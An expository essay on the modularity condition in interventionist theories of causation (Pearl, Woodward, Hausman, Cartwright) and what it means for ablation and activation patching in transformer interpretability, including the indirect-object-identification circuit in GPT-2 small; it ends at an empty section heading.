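# Modularity of Causal Roles in Neural Networks Under Intervention

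## Transformers as causal systems, and how researchers intervene on them

Interventionist theories of causation hold that X is a cause of Y if some outside change to X would change Y. They usually add a condition called modularity, which requires that changing one mechanism in a system leave the others working as before.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks. Its researchers overwrite the output of one internal part of a language model and infer what that part was doing from the change in the model's predictions. This inference is easy if the rest of the network behaves as it did before. But in transformers, the design behind most current language models, later layers often make up for some of what the researcher removed.

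### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation each, stating how the variable's direct causes fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Cut down to two equations, it looks like this:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Gas level and Flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), Igniter and Meat on are 0 or 1, and Meat cooked runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). In this short version, Gas level, Igniter and Meat on have no equations, and their values come from outside the model. With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat ends up well done.

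Intervening on a variable means setting its value without going through its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(Flame = 1). The intervention replaces the first equation with Flame = 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. Intervening differs from observing because someone who sees a low flame can infer that the gas is low, while someone who set the flame by hand learns nothing about the gas.

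The encyclopedia suggests doing this by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it. If the kerosene also soaked the meat, the second equation would no longer describe the grill and the prediction would fail. The do-operation gives correct answers only when the equations it leaves unchanged still hold after the actual intervention.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply this framework to neural networks. Their "hard" intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, as in the grill example, and a "soft" one replaces it with some other function. They also point out that networks are unusual objects of causal study because researchers already have all the low-level causal facts, since every weight is recorded, and can set any internal quantity exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. But researchers still lack a shorter description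 that a person could follow.

### The forward pass as a set of equations

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. Much of the work below uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP).

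For each token position the model holds a vector x, which starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and one for its position. Every layer then adds to it:

x′ = x + head₁(x) + … + head₁₂(x)

x (next layer) = x′ + MLP(x′)

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector.

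**Attention heads** carry information from one position to another. A head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. From the stream at each position it computes a query q = Qx, a key k = Kx and a value v = Vx. The weight that position t gives to an earlier position s (or to itself) comes from the match between t's query and s's key:

A(t, s) = exp(q(t) · k(s)) / Σᵣ exp(q(t) · k(r))

output at t = O · Σₛ A(t, s) v(s)

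The first line is a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1. It leaves out a constant scaling factor, and the sum over r runs over all positions up to t. A head "attends" to a token when the weight on that token is large. Suppose the text is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and some head, at the last position, gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9. The head then writes mostly a transformed copy of whatever the stream held at "Mary". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head moves information from (set by Q and K) is separate from what it moves (set by V and O).

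**MLP layers** work on each position alone. With σ a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and with learned matrices W₁ and W₂ and learned offsets b₁ and b₂,

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The entries of σ(W₁x + b₁) are the layer's neurons.

**Normalization** comes before every attention layer and every MLP, and once more at the end. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides by the length of what remains, after which a learned rescaling follows:

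N(x) = (x − mean(x)) / |x − mean(x)|

So each x inside the formulas for heads and MLPs is strictly N(x).

The model computes its **output scores**, or logits, by multiplying the final stream by an output matrix U: logits = U · N(x). A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

Written this way, a transformer is a structural causal model. Its variables are the outputs of each head and MLP at each position, the formulas are its structural equations, and the input tokens correspond to the gas level. No component depends on a later one, so the input determines every value.

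The transformer differs from the grill in how many causes each variable has. Meat cooked had two, whereas the direct causes of a head in layer 9 (counting from 0) include the outputs of all 108 heads and nine MLPs in the layers below it, because they are all added into the sum that the head reads. Elhage and colleagues call attention heads "independent and additive". This is exactly true within a single layer, because no head's equation includes the output of another head in the same layer. Between layers it can hold only approximately. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, so two heads may write and read in directions that never overlap, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

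### Overwriting a component

To perform a do-operation on a transformer, researchers replace a component's output during the forward pass and let the rest of the computation run. When they do this to remove the component's contribution, they call it ablation, or a knockout, and they differ on which replacement value to use.

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of reference inputs.
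- Resample ablation puts in the output that the same component had on one other input.

The choice of replacement value matters because most of these values never occur in a transformer during training. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on a component's typical output as a constant offset, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the information the component carried. Mean ablation avoids the worst of this damage, but the mean can also be unrealistic. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example in which a component's outputs lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no real output falls. Resampling uses a value that the component does produce, though it may fit badly with the rest of the current run.

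Activation patching uses the same replacement to locate information in the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores all its internal activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", for which the answer is "Berlin". In a third run, the researcher uses the Germany prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If "Paris" becomes much more likely, that component carries information about the country that the later layers use.

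Patching also works in the other direction, where putting a Germany value into the France run is resample ablation. Rai and colleagues explain that restoring one component in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting one component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. When several components can do the same job, the two tests can easily give different results, since each component may be sufficient while none is necessary.

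Most studies measure an intervention's effect as the change in logit difference, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin". A component that raises both logits equally is therefore correctly counted as having no effect. Probabilities are less dependable because they can hide components that push against the right answer.

There is also a way to estimate a component's effect on the output without intervening at all. The final stream is a sum with one term per component, so if one ignores the last normalization, the logits are a sum as well:

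logits = U · embedding + Σ U · (output of component c), summed over all c

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John" by subtracting the row of U for "John" from the row for "Mary" and taking the dot product of the result with the head's output. It takes little compute, but it has two weaknesses. The final normalization divides by the length of the whole sum, so a component's share depends on the outputs of all the others. The method also covers only a component's direct effect on the output, so a head that matters because it redirects the attention of a later head can score close to zero. Rai and colleagues class results from such methods as correlational and advise caution in drawing causal conclusions from them.

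### Indirect object identification and its circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). Like the example about Mary and John above, the prompts contain two names, one of which appears again as the subject of the second clause, and the correct continuation is the other name. By convention, S1 and S2 are the positions of the first and second mentions of the subject, and END is the position of the last token, where the model makes its prediction. IO is the indirect object, here "Mary".

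Wang and colleagues generated the prompts from 15 templates, with names drawn from a list of 100. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the mean logit difference between IO and S was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave IO the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. The lower figure presumably reflects a stricter test, in which the correct name must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

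Wang and colleagues removed components by mean ablation because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences from the same templates as the IOI prompts, but with three unrelated names in place of the original two. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved that repetition, which the model needs for the task.

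They suggest that the model solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and then outputting the one that is left. Working back from the logits, they identified 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, and an arrow points from the position where a head acts to the one it attends to.

| Class | Heads | Attention | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
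| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 → S1 | copy information about the subject one position along |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 → token after S1 | give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
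| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → IO | raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END → IO | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END → names, varying by head | contribute little until someone removes the name movers |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others, and it is good for the name movers. When researchers pass a name through the V and O matrices of one of these heads and then through the output matrix, the same name is among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy".

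Wang and colleagues used activation patching to replace the output of all four S-inhibition heads with their output on sentences where the two names had exchanged roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. By changing the sentences more selectively, they separated two signals in the heads' output, one for the position of S1 and one for the identity of the name. Inverting the position signal alone lowered the logit difference to −0.99, while inverting the name signal alone lowered it only to 1.77.

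Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit left the logit difference within 0.46 of the intact model's. That is a good result for 26 heads out of 144, but it concerns only attention heads, since the MLPs, normalization and embeddings kept running. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, an effect that could not be seen by ablating them one at a time.

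The backup heads pose a similar problem within the circuit. When a researcher overwrites the output of name mover 9.9, the model's weights stay the same, and so does the equation for backup head 10.10. But the head now reads a different stream, so what it adds to the output may also differ. The table describes each class by what it does, and most of those descriptions rest on experiments that altered some part of the network and let the rest respond. This raises the question of whether the other parts keep their causal roles when a researcher changes one.

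## The modularity condition and the autonomy of mechanisms

Interventionists state this requirement in terms of structural equations. A set of equations is modular if setting any one variable from outside, and so replacing its equation, would leave every other equation true. The values of the other variables may still change, as the meat's did in the gas grill example.

The standard version of the modularity condition comes from Hausman and Woodward (1999), *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. As Evans and Shrapnel restate it in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*, an intervention on X does not alter the relation between an effect Y and any of Y's causes that lie off the causal path from X to Y. They add that the condition is relative to a range of interventions, background conditions and a chosen level of detail. So a system may be modular under small changes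 but not large ones, or in a coarse description but not a fine one.

### Level invariance

Hausman and Woodward also use a condition called level invariance, which applies to one equation at a time. An equation is level invariant if it keeps holding when someone intervenes on the variables on its right-hand side. They argue that a level-invariant equation states a true causal law. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2009) points out that their arguments for this thesis and for the causal Markov condition, discussed below, are entirely separable. Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) requires every equation in a modular system to be level invariant and to be replaceable without disturbing the others.

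The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contains an example that shows how far apart the two requirements are. With numbers in place of its letters, it starts from these equations:

Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

U and V are error terms, which stand for all the causes that the model leaves out. Substituting the first equation into the second gives another system:

Y = 2X + U

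Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

Both systems have the same solutions. With X = 1 and the error terms at 0, Y is 2 and Z is 7 in each. Nobody could tell the systems apart by observing X, Y and Z. If the original system is the true one, setting X to 2 gives Y = 4 and Z = 14. The equation Z = 7X + W also gives 14, so it is level invariant. Setting Y to 0 while leaving X at 1 lowers Z to 1, but the equation still gives 7.

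The equation fails here because its 7 includes the 2 from Y's equation (7 = 1 + 3 × 2), which the experimenter has just replaced. Every equation in the substituted system is level invariant, yet the system is not modular.

### Autonomy in econometrics

Economists faced this problem in the 1930s. They could rarely run experiments, and many different systems of equations fitted their data equally well. In a 1938 memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's models of the business cycle, the economist Ragnar Frisch called a relation autonomous to the extent that it would still hold if the other relations in the economy changed. By this measure, Z = 7X + W has little autonomy.

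Trygve Haavelmo, Frisch's former student, explained the idea with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Speed tests on a flat, dry road might yield an exact relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and a driver could use it. But the relation would break down as soon as some working part of the car changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold.

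Herbert Simon used the same idea to decide which variables cause which. Adding a multiple of one equation to another, as the substitution above did, leaves the solutions unchanged, so the solutions alone cannot fix the direction of causation. In *Causal Ordering and Identifiability* (1953), Simon proposed picking out the equations that an experimenter, or nature, could alter one at a time. In 1960 the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented an intervention by replacing a variable's equation with a constant, the operation Pearl later wrote as do.

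Pearl gives each variable an equation of the form Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), where Paᵢ are the variable's direct causes, or "parents", and Uᵢ is its error term. He takes each equation to represent an autonomous mechanism, in the economists' sense. Setting Xᵢ then means putting it under a new mechanism "while keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed". Not everyone in this tradition thinks all causal systems work this way. Cartwright argues that causality can exist without the modularity condition. In *Modularity*, she counts Pearl, Woodward, Hausman and several economists among those who think the condition is universal, but lists Simon only as a possible member of the group.

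### What the do-operation takes for granted

The equations above also show what goes wrong when this assumption is false. Suppose that X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that U is 0 three times out of four and 2 otherwise, and that V is −1 or 1 with equal probability, all independently of one another. The joint distribution has one factor per variable:

P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | x, y)

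Someone who observes Y = 2 can infer that X is probably 1, because X = 1 produces that value three times as often as X = 0 does. The average of Z in these cases is ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 6 = 6.75. Someone who sets Y to 2 learns nothing about X. To predict the result, one drops the factor for Y and keeps the others:

P(x, z | do(Y = 2)) = P(x) · P(z | x, Y = 2)

The average of Z is now ½ × 7 + ½ × 6 = 6.5. Pearl and his colleagues call this rule the truncated factorization. It takes P(z | x, y) from data in which nobody intervened, which is valid only if Z's equation stays the same when someone sets Y. If setting Y also lowered Y's coefficient in Z's equation from 3 to 2, the average would be 4.5, and we could not detect this from the observational data.

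Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, prove that the truncated factorization is equivalent to a pair of conditions on single variables. One of them is the Markov condition, which requires each variable to be independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are given. The other is modularity in probabilistic form:

P(vᵢ | paᵢ, do(s)) = P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

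Here S is any set of variables that includes neither Vᵢ nor its direct causes. In words, given the values of a variable's direct causes, intervening elsewhere makes no difference to that variable.

These conditions imply the truncated factorization. By the Markov condition, the distribution after an intervention is a product with one factor per variable. The factors for the variables that the experimenter set equal 1, and by modularity all the other factors keep their old values. The converse also holds, so anyone who uses the truncated factorization has assumed modularity.

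The local form is also easier to test. Bareinboim and colleagues consider two graphs for fire and smoke, one with an arrow from fire to smoke and one with the arrow reversed. Either graph can fit any joint distribution of the two variables. But smoke has no causes in the reversed graph, so modularity would require that lighting a fire not change the probability of smoke, when in fact it does.

Pearl builds the condition into the meaning of an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this makes it circular to define causation in terms of interventions, because the mechanism linking X to Y is among those that must stay intact. Woodward therefore puts conditions only on the outside influence that sets X. This influence must take complete control of X. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, share with Y a cause that affects Y without going through X, or change Y's other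 causes. For example, giving patients a drug violates the requirement about routes if the act of giving it has a placebo effect.

Evans and Shrapnel call an intervention that affects Y by another route "fat-handed". Adding the kerosene was fat-handed because it soaked the meat as well as feeding the flame, and a more careful cook could have avoided this. A failure of modularity is worse, because even the most precise intervention possible would change the other equations. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since in both cases the experimenter sees only that the effect differs from the prediction.

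### Distinct equations, distinct mechanisms

Interventionists expect modularity because they want each equation to represent a distinct mechanism. If nobody could alter one mechanism without altering another, even in principle, it is unclear in what sense they are two mechanisms. The equation Z = 7X + W does not describe a single mechanism, because the coefficient on X combines X's direct influence on Z with its influence through Y.

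Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, turned this thought into a requirement on models of mechanisms. An acceptable model must describe an organized set of parts. The behavior of each part must follow a generalization that is invariant under some interventions, and it must be possible to change each generalization independently of the others. The model must also show how changing a part or its inputs would affect the overall output.

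His simplest example is a block sliding down an inclined plane. Gravity pulls the block down the slope, and friction resists with a force μN, where N is the force pressing the block against the surface and μ depends on the materials. For a plane at angle φ, the acceleration is

a = g sin φ − μ g cos φ

A block on a 30-degree slope, with g = 9.8 and μ = 0.2, accelerates at about 3.2 metres per second squared. Greasing the plane so that μ falls to 0.1 raises this to about 4.05 and leaves the gravitational term at 4.9. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the block would accelerate at only 0.5 on the ungreased plane. N and the friction would both be smaller there, but friction would still equal μN. An experimenter can alter either relation and use the other, unchanged, to work out the new motion.

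Woodward's biological example is the system that controls whether the bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose. François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that a regulatory gene produces a repressor protein, which blocks the genes for the enzymes, and that lactose works by disabling the repressor. On this model, a mutation that destroys the repressor should leave the enzyme genes working as before but permanently switched on. The mutant cells do make the enzymes in full amounts whether or not lactose is present. If lactose had acted directly on the enzyme genes, the mutants would still have needed it. The inference from the mutants to the normal cell depends on modularity, since it assumes that breaking the repressor gene did not also change how the enzyme genes work.

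Woodward concludes that a proposed division into parts is wrong if changing one part always changes the rules for other parts. He thinks that much of mechanics and molecular biology passes this test, but that psychologists rarely offer convincing evidence that the boxes in their diagrams of the mind can be changed separately. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, he later accepted that many biological systems may need less machine-like explanations.

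*The Manipulated Mechanism* (Goodman-Wilson, 2011) distinguishes this sense of "modular" from those used in psychology and biology. For philosopher Jerry Fodor, a mental module is a specialized system, such as early vision, that works without access to most of what the person knows. This is why some optical illusions persist even when people know they are illusions. In biology, a developmental module is a group of traits that develop largely independently of the rest of the organism. Being modular in either sense doesn't determine whether a system is modular under intervention. An attention head that reads from more than a hundred earlier components is the opposite of a Fodorian module, but its equation could still stay the same when a researcher overwrites one of those components.

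### From modularity to the causal Markov condition

Hausman and Woodward also used modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, the main principle by which statisticians infer causes from correlations. It generalizes what the philosopher David Papineau calls Reichenbach's principle, that two correlated quantities must have some causal link. Under this condition, a variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. For example, falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the two are correlated, but among days with the same pressure the reading gives no further information about the storm. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who rejects the condition must also reject the view that causes are means of manipulating their effects.

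The three-variable system can illustrate their argument. Suppose an analyst accepts the substituted equations and concludes that X causes both Y and Z, with no causal link between Y and Z.

1. Among cases with X = 1, Y is sometimes 2 and sometimes 4. Z averages 7 in the cases where Y is 2 and 13 in those where Y is 4. Y and Z are therefore correlated even though Y's only direct cause is constant.
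2. With X constant, only the error term U can make Y vary.
3. Assume that U affects nothing except through Y, and that U is independent of every other cause of Z. A change in U then does to Y what an experimenter would do by setting it.
4. Z would therefore also change if an experimenter intervened on Y.
5. If Y did not cause Z, then by modularity an intervention on Y would leave Z's distribution as it was. So Y does cause Z, and the analyst has left out an arrow.

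The general conclusion is that if Y does not cause Z, the two are independent given Y's direct causes.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about error terms in step 3. The analyst could keep the original conclusion by replying that the errors in the substituted equations, U and 3U + V, are correlated, which modularity does not rule out. Suppose two quantities, A and B, always match when no one intervenes, though they have no common cause and neither influences the other. If an experimenter sets A, B does not respond, so the system is perfectly modular, yet it violates the Markov condition. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argue that such spontaneous correlations violate widely shared expectations that come with the manipulation view of causes. Most people do have these expectations, but they are an additional premise.

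Pearl's framework assumes independent error terms, and the Markov condition follows from this without modularity. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that once a variable's direct causes are constant, it varies only with its error term, which is independent of all the others. They add modularity as a further assumption for predicting the effects of interventions. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) similarly treats the independence of the equations for different variables as "a natural and critical assumption".

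After Cartwright's objections, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in their argument and rebuilt it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still judged the proof invalid. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, agreed that it was invalid and also found the proof's conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition.

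Steel traced the argument's invalidity partly to their use of interventions that cut a variable off from its normal causes. In the example of A and B, cutting A off from its error term removes the correlation that the argument depends on detecting. He also blamed their version of modularity for comparing variables only two at a time. Suppose one error term records a coin toss, a second records another toss, and a third records whether the two tosses matched. Any two of these are independent, but the first two together determine the third. Steel thought a reformulated modularity condition could make the argument valid, but doubted that it would give any new insight into the basis of the Markov condition. He is probably right, since assuming fully independent errors is already enough to derive the Markov condition.

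In any case, this way of inferring causes from correlations does not work for transformers. A forward pass contains no error terms, so a head's inputs fully determine its output. The Markov condition therefore holds trivially for every component, and step 2 cannot be applied. Researchers have to intervene on a transformer's components to find out whether they keep their causal roles.

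## Cartwright's case against modularity, and the replies

Hausman and Woodward argue for the Markov condition from the premise that causal systems are modular. Cartwright rejects both the premise and the argument. She thinks causal systems differ too much for any such condition to hold for all of them, and that many ordinary machines are not modular. Whether her examples succeed depends on what it takes for one effect to be able to change without the others changing.

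### Replaceable laws and separate causes

Cartwright describes two ways in which this could be possible. In the first, nature allows another system with the same laws, except that one effect's law is replaced by a law fixing that effect at some value. Pearl's do-operation requires laws that are replaceable in this way. Cartwright accepts that there could be alternative laws, since she thinks laws arise from stable arrangements of things and other arrangements are possible. But she sees no reason why there must always be an arrangement that changes only one law.

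Alternatively, the laws may stay exactly as they are while each effect has a cause of its own, one that affects no other part of the system directly and can bring the effect to any value in its range. A system like this has separate causes. Most of Cartwright's 2001 paper concerns this version, and she confines it to deterministic linear systems. She calls such a system "epistemically convenient" if it has the form

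x₁ = u₁

x₂ = a₂₁x₁ + u₂

x₃ = a₃₁x₁ + a₃₂x₂ + u₃

and so on, with causes on the right. The u's are the separate causes. Any combination of their values must be possible, they must be probabilistically independent, and none of them may be 0 with certainty.

The convenience is that an experimenter can easily test a causal claim by John Stuart Mill's method of concomitant variation, changing the supposed cause and watching whether the effect changes with it. Suppose air pressure P is u₁, a barometer reads B = P + u₂, and the strength of a storm is S = −2P + u₃. Past records might fit the line S = −1.5B + error well. If that line described a causal relation, pushing the needle up by one unit by changing u₂ alone would weaken the storm by 1.5, but the storm doesn't weaken. When the pressure rises by one unit and u₂ and u₃ stay fixed, the storm weakens by 2, as S = −2P + error implies.

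Cartwright proves the general result that, in an epistemically convenient system, a regression equation lists genuine causes with the right coefficients if and only if it gives the right change in the effect whenever any one of those causes varies through its own u.

Cartwright explains in *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* that the theorem is harder to use than it looks. All the other u's in the system have to stay fixed, including those of causes nobody has thought of. If u₃ happened to fall by 1.5 each time someone pushed the needle up, the false equation would pass the test.

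The same paper also contains a theorem for replaceable laws. An equation that fits the values in a system is a causal law if and only if it remains true when the laws for any one or more of the variables on its right-hand side are replaced by fixed values. In *Cartwright's Theorem and Procedural Approach to Causality*, Kawalec objects that a procedural account of causality permits only a narrower class of interventions, so the half of the theorem that goes from correctness to invariance fails. If the theorem holds, Cartwright has given interventionists a better proof than they had. But the theorem assumes that the altered systems exist, and she notes that the existence of the original system doesn't guarantee this.

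### The toaster, the bomb and the sealed device

In Cartwright's toaster, heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. A magnet then releases a lever, which pushes up the rack holding the toast and also breaks the circuit. To be epistemically convenient, the toaster would need a further cause that acts on the rack alone, but the rack is bolted to the lever and has to move with it.

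According to Cartwright, Hausman answers that the lever is only part of the cause. A complete cause also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and two effects are unlikely to share all of these. For instance, only the rack depends on its bolts.

Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of why these causal laws hold, not one of the causes that the laws relate. Even if the bolts count as causes, they don't vary in the way the theorem requires. In toasters built to this design, the rack is always bolted on. A real factory produces a few toasters with loose racks, but nothing guarantees that this fault is independent of the others. Disturbances tend to destroy the connection between cause and effect, whereas a separate cause has to add to the effect or subtract from it in a controlled way.

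Her reply settles the question of separate causes, and Goodman-Wilson accepts it with some reservations. He points out that unbolting the rack does not supply a separate cause, because it disconnects the rack from the lever. By the same reasoning, though, the toaster is not a counterexample to replaceable laws. Someone with a screwdriver can free the rack and set it at any height, and the lever will still break the circuit.

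Goodman-Wilson finds it absurd that the choice of variables could decide whether an experimenter can change two things separately. If a model lists only the movement of the rack and the breaking of the circuit, neither has a cause in the model, so an experimenter could apparently change either from outside. If the model also includes the lever, both have a cause and the experimenter can't change either separately. But Cartwright's definition already covers this case. The rack and the circuit still never vary separately in the model without the lever, so that model isn't epistemically convenient either.

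Her other two devices are imaginary. If every effect must have a separate cause, nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused, or a machine that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so well that reaching one part means disturbing all of them. Anyone who holds that all causal systems are epistemically convenient must say either that such devices are impossible or that whatever happens inside them is not causation, and neither answer is attractive.

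Woodward has a third option, because *Making Things Happen* requires only that an intervention make sense, not that anyone could carry it out. His example is the moon, which causes the tides even though there may be no physical way to move it without also affecting them by another route. Newton's theory still lets us calculate what the tides would do if the moon were elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer could work out what the bomb would do if its fuse went out.

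This answer saves the condition but makes it less useful. Cartwright points out that to work out what would happen in an imaginary class of toasters with loose racks, one usually has to know the causal connections in the toaster already. So a sealed machine may be modular in Woodward's sense, but nobody could use that fact to find out its causal structure.

### A test mistaken for a truth condition

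Cartwright suspects that people believe in universal modularity because it makes causes easy to test. She credits the philosopher Arthur Fine with the idea that its defenders confuse what makes a causal claim true with what would make it easy to check. Her doctoral students suggested a variant, that defenders confuse truth with usefulness to people who want to act. She also suspects defenders of wishful thinking about how conveniently the world is arranged.

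She then argues that separate causes are not even necessary for the test. Suppose that u₁ raises x₁ by b per unit, that x₁ raises the effect by c per unit, and that u₁ also influences the effect by other routes. Then

(change in effect) / (b × change in u₁) = c + A

where A is the influence by the other routes, divided by b. Say that a course of pills raises the level of a drug by 2 units, that each unit adds 3 points to a recovery score, and that being looked after adds another 4. The score rises by 10, and 10/2 = 5, which is the 3 we want plus an A of 2. A separate cause would make A zero. But zero is a value like any other, and an experimenter needs to know A in either case.

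Medical researchers routinely work without separate causes. They give the control group a dummy treatment and expect the placebo effects to balance, rather than looking for a way to give the drug without a placebo effect. Cartwright grants that separate causes make randomized trials much easier, and she calls such causes convenient for that reason.

The argument works well against Hausman's claim that people need a notion of causation because they act, and that the possibility of intervention is therefore essential to it. Someone who knows every route by which an action affects the outcome can act successfully without a cause that can be manipulated separately. The argument has less force against Woodward, who holds that the link with experiment is part of the content of causal claims. An objection to him has to show that some true causal claims lack this content. The bomb and the sealed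 device are meant to show this, but they again raise the question of what "possible" means.

Pearl argues instead that without modularity, it would be ambiguous to ask what would have happened if some variable had been different. Suppose a barometer's reading depends only on the pressure, and we ask whether there would have been a storm if it had read lower. Pearl's rules change the reading but none of its causes, so the answer is no. Cartwright observes that other rules are just as definite. For example, one could change the reading by changing the pressure, and then the answer is yes.

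Pearl can respond that only his rules make the answer match the causal facts. Cartwright concedes this for epistemically convenient systems but denies that we can learn anything from it about other systems. When she collected her papers in a book, Pearl (2007) complained in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* that she rarely says how economists ought to think about causes and effects in their models. The complaint is fair, although she would answer that no single way of thinking about causes suits every model.

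### The carburetor

Cartwright's toaster example does not challenge the claim that causal laws are replaceable, but another of her examples, in *Causation*, is meant to. In a talk at the London School of Economics, Pearl had illustrated modularity with a circuit diagram in which each input could change independently. Cartwright replies that giving every causal connection its own physical mechanism wastes space and materials, and that engineers often want one part to do several jobs.

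A carburetor mixes fuel and air for an engine. The pistons suck air through a tube with a narrow section, where the air speeds up, its pressure drops, and the low pressure draws fuel out of a nozzle. Cartwright writes four equations, for the fuel in the chamber, the airflow, the fuel leaving the nozzle's tube and the air pressure. Each contains parameters that depend on the shape of the chamber. She argues that nobody can change one equation without redesigning the chamber and so changing the others.

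A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much this proves. Suppose that

Airflow = 2 × Suction

Fuel = 0.5 × Airflow

With a suction of 4, the airflow is 8 and the fuel is 4. An engineer who wants an airflow of 12 could widen the venturi until the first coefficient is 3. But a wider venturi produces a smaller drop in pressure, and the second coefficient might fall to 0.3. The fuel would then be 3.6, less than before, even though more air is passing through. Cartwright warns that anyone who widens the venturi to get more acceleration may be surprised in this way.

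The engineer could also leave the venturi alone and fit a fan that drives the airflow to 12, as Goodman-Wilson proposes. The second equation is unchanged, so the fuel would then be 6. Fitting the fan amounts to a do-operation on the airflow.

So the carburetor is modular, at least for the airflow, if changing an equation means overriding it, but not if it means changing a coefficient. Interventionists have tended to treat these two kinds of change as the same. In Woodward's inclined-plane example, grease changes only the coefficient of friction. The carburetor's coefficients cannot be changed separately like that, so his demand for independently changeable generalizations is too strong for it.

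Hausman and Woodward could reply that mechanisms nobody can alter separately are not distinct, so the carburetor's four equations describe fewer than four mechanisms. Cartwright (2002), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, asks what the equation for a single shared mechanism would be, and which quantities it would relate. Her objection is reasonable, because there are four effects to account for, and deciding afterwards that they share a mechanism would protect the modularity condition from any counterexample.

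Goodman-Wilson wants to defend modularity without requiring distinct mechanisms. In his view, modularity concerns what would happen during an intervention and implies nothing about how independent the parts were beforehand. Experimenters can therefore create the independence they need. To isolate the effect of the venturi's shape on the fuel, they could reshape the venturi and use the fan to bring the airflow back to its old value. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did something similar with nerve cells, in which the membrane voltage and the current affect each other. They used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage fixed while they measured the current.

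Goodman-Wilson admits that this account makes modularity "quite easy" to satisfy, perhaps too easy. The fan experiment gives the right answer only if the fan doesn't disturb the other equations, and an experimenter has to establish that separately for each device.

### The proof of the Markov condition

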